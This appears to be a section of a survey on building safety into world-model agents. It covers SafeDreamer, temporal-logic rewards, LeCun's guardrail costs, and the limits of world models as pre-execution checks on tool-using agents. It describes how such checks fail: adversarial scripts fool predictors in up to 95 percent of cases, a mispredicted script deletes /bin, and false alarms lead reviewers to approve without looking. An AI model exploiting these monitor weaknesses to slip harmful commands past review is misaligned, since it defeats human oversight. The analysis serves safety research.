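*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji et al., 2023) adds constraints to DreamerV3. Its world model predicts a cost as well as a reward for each imagined state, and a second critic estimates costs beyond the end of a rollout. One version trains a policy on imagined 15-step rollouts with a Lagrange multiplier. The others plan before each action with a form of the cross-entropy method that samples about 500 action sequences and sets aside those whose predicted cost exceeds the limit. If too few sequences meet the limit,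 the planner ranks all the sequences by cost alone.

The planning versions use no gradient with respect to the actions. Huang and colleagues say they train the first version's policy by backpropagating through the rollouts, but their published loss treats the predicted returns as constants, so it is unclear which gradient produced their results.

SafeDreamer was tested on five tasks in which simulated robots use camera images to reach goals, push boxes or press buttons without hitting obstacles. It earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier constrained agent, with 94.3 percent lower penalties for safety violations. LAMBDA also has a world model, so this comparison doesn't measure the benefit of having one. On two tasks with sensor readings instead of images, constrained model-free methods reduced their penalties but didn't earn much reward, and SafeDreamer did better on both measures.

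Three further tests, with the trained policy, give exact figures:

| Test | Agent | Performance | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving in traffic | SafeDreamer | Arrived in 100% of drives | 2.2 |
| Driving in traffic | PPO with a penalty in the reward | Arrived in 72% of drives | 14.1 |
| Car racing | SafeDreamer | Reward of 763 | 0.04 |
| Car racing | DreamerV3, without constraints | Reward of 775 | 580 |
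| Formula One track | SafeDreamer | Reward of 25.3 | 0.43 |
| Formula One track | DreamerV3, without constraints | Reward of 32.2 | 56.4 |

In the traffic task, the cost is 1 for every step in which the car is in a collision or off the road. SafeDreamer learned to stop when the traffic ahead was dense and continue when it thinned. This task gives the clearest numerical comparison with a model-free method, but PPO had a fixed penalty instead of a constraint, and training and testing used the same road. Compared with DreamerV3, safety reduced the reward by under 2 percent in car racing and by about a fifth on the Formula One track.

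Huang and colleagues usually set the cost limit for tasks with images to 2 rather than 0. The learned cost model predicts a small cost even in safe states, so with a limit of 0 the planner might reject every plan. Even a planner that used the true simulator instead of a learned model had trouble avoiding moving obstacles, because it looked only 15 steps ahead and had no critic to estimate costs beyond that.

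SafeDreamer still has to encounter danger during training to learn about it. Its first data come from random actions, and the driving agent took 4 million steps in the simulator. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) avoids this trial and error for a driving agent by training DreamerV3's world model on a fixed set of recordings, then training the policy on imagined rollouts with safety estimates. The agent causes no accidents while it learns, but the world model can be relied on only for the kinds of danger in the recordings.

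### Requirements on a whole trajectory

A limit on total cost can't express the order in which things must happen. Linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually", can. Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025), in *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation*, give the example of a car that is travelling at 10 metres per second and must brake at a constant rate. There are parking areas from 10 to 20 metres and from 30 to 40 metres ahead, with grass between them. The requirement is

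eventually always parked, and always not on the grass

At a deceleration of a, the car stops after 50/a metres. Braking at 1.5 metres per second squared stops it in the further parking area, at 33 metres, but it crosses the grass to get there. Only rates between 2.5 and 5 satisfy the formula. A strict reward is therefore flat except for jumps at those two rates, so its pathwise gradient provides no information.

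To fix this, Bozkurt and colleagues first translate the formula into an automaton, a small program whose state records what has happened so far, such as whether the car has touched the grass. They then replace each condition of the form g(s) > 0 with a probability:

1 / (1 + exp(−g(s)))

A car that stops at 20.8 metres misses the condition x < 20 by 0.8 metres, so the condition gets a probability of 0.31 instead of 0, and braking slightly harder raises that probability. The automaton's state becomes a list of probabilities, which the program updates by matrix multiplication, so the whole reward is differentiable. This method relaxes only the conditions. The car's actions are already continuous, so it can stop at 20.1 metres, whereas a tool-using agent can't run a mixture of two commands.

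The experiments used four simulated systems, trained in a hand-written differentiable simulator. Three of them were legged robots, which always had to keep their bodies above a critical height and also had to reach a certain speed and then stop. The pathwise methods were SHAC and AHAC, a variant of SHAC that adjusts its rollout length when contacts occur. All methods received the same softened reward, which lies between 0 and 1 and approximates the probability of satisfying the whole formula.

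| System | SHAC and AHAC | PPO, after 100 million steps | SAC, after 100 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on cart | Above 0.8 within 20 million steps | One of five runs learned nothing useful | No run learned anything useful |
| Hopper, one leg | Above 0.8 within 20 million steps | Converged only at the end | One run stuck |
| Cheetah, two legs | Above 0.9 | Suboptimal | Stuck at poor policies |
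| Ant, four legs | Near-optimal, quickly | Suboptimal | Suboptimal |

When Bozkurt and colleagues gave SHAC and AHAC the strict reward instead, both did much worse and mostly fell behind PPO and SAC. With simpler formulas, all four methods eventually scored above 0.9. The advantage therefore came from the reward's slope on requirements that are hard to satisfy by chance.

These scores don't show how often each policy was unsafe. A robot could score 0.8 because it sometimes fell or because it sometimes failed to stop, and the main results don't count safety violations separately. The softened conditions also give partial credit for slight violations. Bozkurt and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error in the return, but the proof appears to cover only the case in which the softened labels get every condition wrong at once, when a single wrong safety condition could be enough to cause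 an error. The simulator was also the test environment, so the results don't show the effect of errors in a learned model.

### LeCun's guardrail costs

The best-known proposal for building safety into a world-model agent comes from Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and executive chairman of the start-up AMI Labs. In *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) presents it as a way to build systems that can reason and plan but remain "steerable and safe". In a talk transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, he calls such systems safe by design and contrasts them with language models, whose safety depends on fine-tuning. Brown University (2026) reported on a lecture in which he described world models as crucial to safe action.

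LeCun (2023) describes the design in slides. A perception module estimates the current state, and a world model predicts the result of an imagined sequence of actions. A task objective measures the result's distance from the goal, and a guardrail objective adds fixed terms meant to ensure safety. The system then searches for the action sequence that minimises these costs. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds that the basic cost is hard-wired and that the cost module is differentiable, so its gradient can pass back through the other modules to guide planning.

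SafeDreamer's trained policy follows its constraint only as well as it learned to, while LeCun's guardrails apply to every plan the system makes, and later training can't weaken them. These guardrails make the system safe only if the world model is accurate where harm occurs, the designer can express the harm as a cost function, the optimiser finds a plan that satisfies the guardrails, and the system carries out that plan.

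### Is the model accurate where harm occurs?

Recordings of a competent agent contain few accidents, so a model trained on them is least reliable in the dangerous situations a guardrail is meant to prevent. The optimiser makes this worse by favouring plans that the model wrongly predicts to be safe. A defender of the proposal can reply that more varied data would close the gap. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) shows that the data collection method can matter a lot even for a very simple system.

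LeJEPA trains a network to turn observations into compressed representations. It makes the representations of related observations, such as two nearby video frames, similar, while keeping the overall distribution of representations normal so that they don't all become identical. Klindt and colleagues prove that the best such representation equals the true state, apart from a rotation or reflection, if the state's variables are independent and normally distributed and drift randomly in a particular way.

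The test used images of a simulated arm with two joints. One dataset used pairs of joint angles drawn from a normal distribution, and the other used frames from 10,000 episodes of an agent pursuing goals. The scores are R² values, where 1 means a perfect linear fit and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

| Training data | Representation predicted from the true angles | Angles read back from the representation |
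|---|---|---|
| Random angles, closely related pairs | 0.95 | 0.95 for both joints together |
| Goal-directed agent, consecutive frames | −0.39 | 0.71 and −0.03 |
| Goal-directed agent, 8 frames apart | 0.50 | 0.80 and 0.78 |
| Goal-directed agent, 64 frames apart | 0.44 | 0.55 and 0.77 |

When the model was trained on consecutive frames from the goal-directed agent, a linear readout recovered nothing about the second joint, so a guardrail that relied on such a readout couldn't have limited that joint's angle. In a planning test, the model trained on random angles did about as well as one with access to the true state, while the model trained on consecutive frames took less direct routes.

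The goal-directed data broke several of the theorem's assumptions, so the experiment doesn't show which one mattered most. The theorem also covers only the representation of the state, not the prediction of how an action will change it. Its guarantee for planning applies only to cost functions that stay the same when the state space is rotated. A cost function that enforces "keep the second joint below 90 degrees" would change, so the designer would first need labelled examples to locate that joint in the representation.

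Klindt and colleagues recommend exploration that resembles a random walk in all directions. A guardrail should prevent this behaviour around people. A designer can let the robot arm explore in an empty room, but the data will then contain no people.

### Can harm be written as a cost?

*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* points out that LeCun leaves the guardrail terms unspecified. How hard they are to write depends on the harm. For a robot that should stay at least a metre away from a person, the cost at distance d could be

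(1 − d)² if d is less than 1, otherwise 0

At 60 centimetres, the cost is 0.16, and backing away 10 centimetres lowers it to 0.09. The cost has a slope everywhere inside the danger zone, and each torque changes the distance slightly, so the gradient can pass through the model to the motors and move the arm away. Outside the zone the slope is zero, but the robot doesn't need to back away there.

For an agent that manages files, the cost might be 1 if it deletes a file the user needs and 0 otherwise. There are no values in between, so a small change to the command can't make the mistake slightly less bad. Counting the lost bytes would give a cost that varies more, but a tiny password file can matter more than a gigabyte of video. Whether a deletion is a mistake also depends on what the user wants, which may not be recorded anywhere on the computer.

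A yes-or-no cost, such as SafeDreamer's driving cost of 0 or 1 at each step, can still guide training if the method compares outcomes instead of differentiating the cost. For a tool-using agent, a score-function method can maximise the reward minus λ times the cost. With λ = 3, an attempt that passes its test (reward 1) but deletes a needed file (cost 1) scores −2. Huang and colleagues note that researchers already use a Lagrangian version of PPO to align language models. With this approach, a person or program must recognise the harm in each attempt, and the agent learns only about harms that occur in its attempts.

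A designer can also replace a constraint on the real harm with a stricter rule that is easy to check, such as a ban on deleting anything outside the project folder. This ban blocks some legitimate work and doesn't protect the files inside the folder.

### Finding a safe plan and carrying it out

When a guardrail is only one term in a summed cost, other terms can outweigh it. If a shortcut past a person lowers the task cost by 5 and raises the guardrail cost by 3, the optimiser selects it. The designer can increase the guardrail's weight or make it a strict limit, but gradient descent may still stop at a poor local optimum, and a planner that looks only a few steps ahead may still reach a state from which every continuation is harmful.

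Checking a plan is easier than finding one, so the program can compute the predicted guardrail cost of the finished plan and refuse to act if it is too high. A poor search then causes a delay instead of an accident, as long as doing nothing is safe. Doing nothing is usually safe for an arm on a workbench, but not for a drone in flight. The check also uses the same model as the search, so it misses any harm that the model fails to predict.

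The system must then carry out the plan it checked. A long plan goes out of date as people move, so controllers usually replan after every action, as SafeDreamer's planning versions do. If this is too slow, the designer can train a policy to act directly, but its actions then go unchecked unless the designer adds a separate test. In software, the harness has to run exactly the command that passed the check, and another program may change the files before it runs.

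### Can people inspect a model-free agent?

*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* argues that a purely predictive model makes an agent much easier to interpret if people can understand the model's hidden states. A model-free agent mixes knowledge of consequences with the tendency to pursue certain results. However, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently capable agent's behaviour reveals an accurate model of its environment, regardless of how the agent was trained.

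The proof works by giving the agent choices. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a push opens a stuck door. The agent can succeed by pressing button A and then having at most k of ten pushes open the door, or by pressing button B and then having more than k open it. A competent agent picks the more likely option. If it switches from B to A when k reaches 3, the door opens on about 30 percent of pushes. The researcher can work this out from the agent's choices without access to its weights.

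If P is the true probability of a transition, the error of this estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the number of subgoals the agent can handle in sequence, and δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. For n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate of a probability of 0.5 is off by at most about 0.07. But the estimate for an accident with a probability of 0.01 can be off by 0.015, so it could be 0. Guaranteeing an error below 0.001 for that accident would take an agent that can handle about 22,000 subgoals in a row. Relative to the probability being estimated, the error bound is therefore loosest for rare accidents, which are often the ones an inspector most needs to find.

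It also assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its rules don't change, that the agent observes everything and chooses without randomness, and that every state can be reached from every other. The last assumption excludes irreversible harm, such as deleting a file that has no backup. Richens and colleagues also show that if an agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action, its behaviour need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

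The method can work even when an agent doesn't meet the theorem's requirements. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, but the recovered model's average error was low and shrank as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose randomly and can't observe everything, although the recovered model is less accurate for random agents.

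So it may be possible to inspect a model-free agent, but this is harder in practice than inspecting one with an explicit model. An inspector can read an explicit model's prediction for a planned action directly, though it may need translating from hidden states. To recover a model from a model-free agent, the inspector needs a list of possible states and many test goals, and has to trust that the agent is trying to achieve those goals. The recovered model describes what actions do, but doesn't show what the agent intends or whether it uses such a model to plan.

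### Checking a command before it runs

A world model can serve as a practical check on a tool-using agent. The agent proposes a command, a language world model predicts the result, and a program or a person compares the prediction with the rules before the command runs. The check needs no gradients and allows yes-or-no rules such as "no file outside this folder disappears".

The check fails if the model predicts a harmless result for a harmful command. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a script meant to delete old build files. The script located the project folder through an environment variable, a named setting that many automated build systems provide. The world model predicted the result as if the variable were set, but it didn't exist on the real computer, so the command deleted the contents of /bin, which holds essential system programs. The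 prediction would have been correct on a typical build server, so a test of average accuracy could easily have missed the problem.

World models can also be attacked. On scripts that Imgrund and colleagues built to cause wrong predictions, existing models failed in up to 95 percent of cases. That figure doesn't measure how often a check would miss harm in ordinary use, and there is little published evidence on that. Even a fairly good check would leave work for people. Suppose one command in 1,000 is harmful, and the check catches 80 percent of harmful commands but wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 commands, it would stop eight of the ten harmful ones and raise about 200 false alarms. A person who has to review 25 harmless commands for every harmful one may start approving them without looking.

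Software agents can often check an action's effects directly, which is better than predicting them. In the earlier log-deletion task, running the `find` command without `-delete` prints the files it would remove. The harness can also look up the value of a variable, run a script in a copy of the folder, or make a backup first. These steps use the real state of the computer, so they would have exposed the missing variable. Predictions are more useful for actions that can't be rehearsed or undone, such as sending an email or making a payment.
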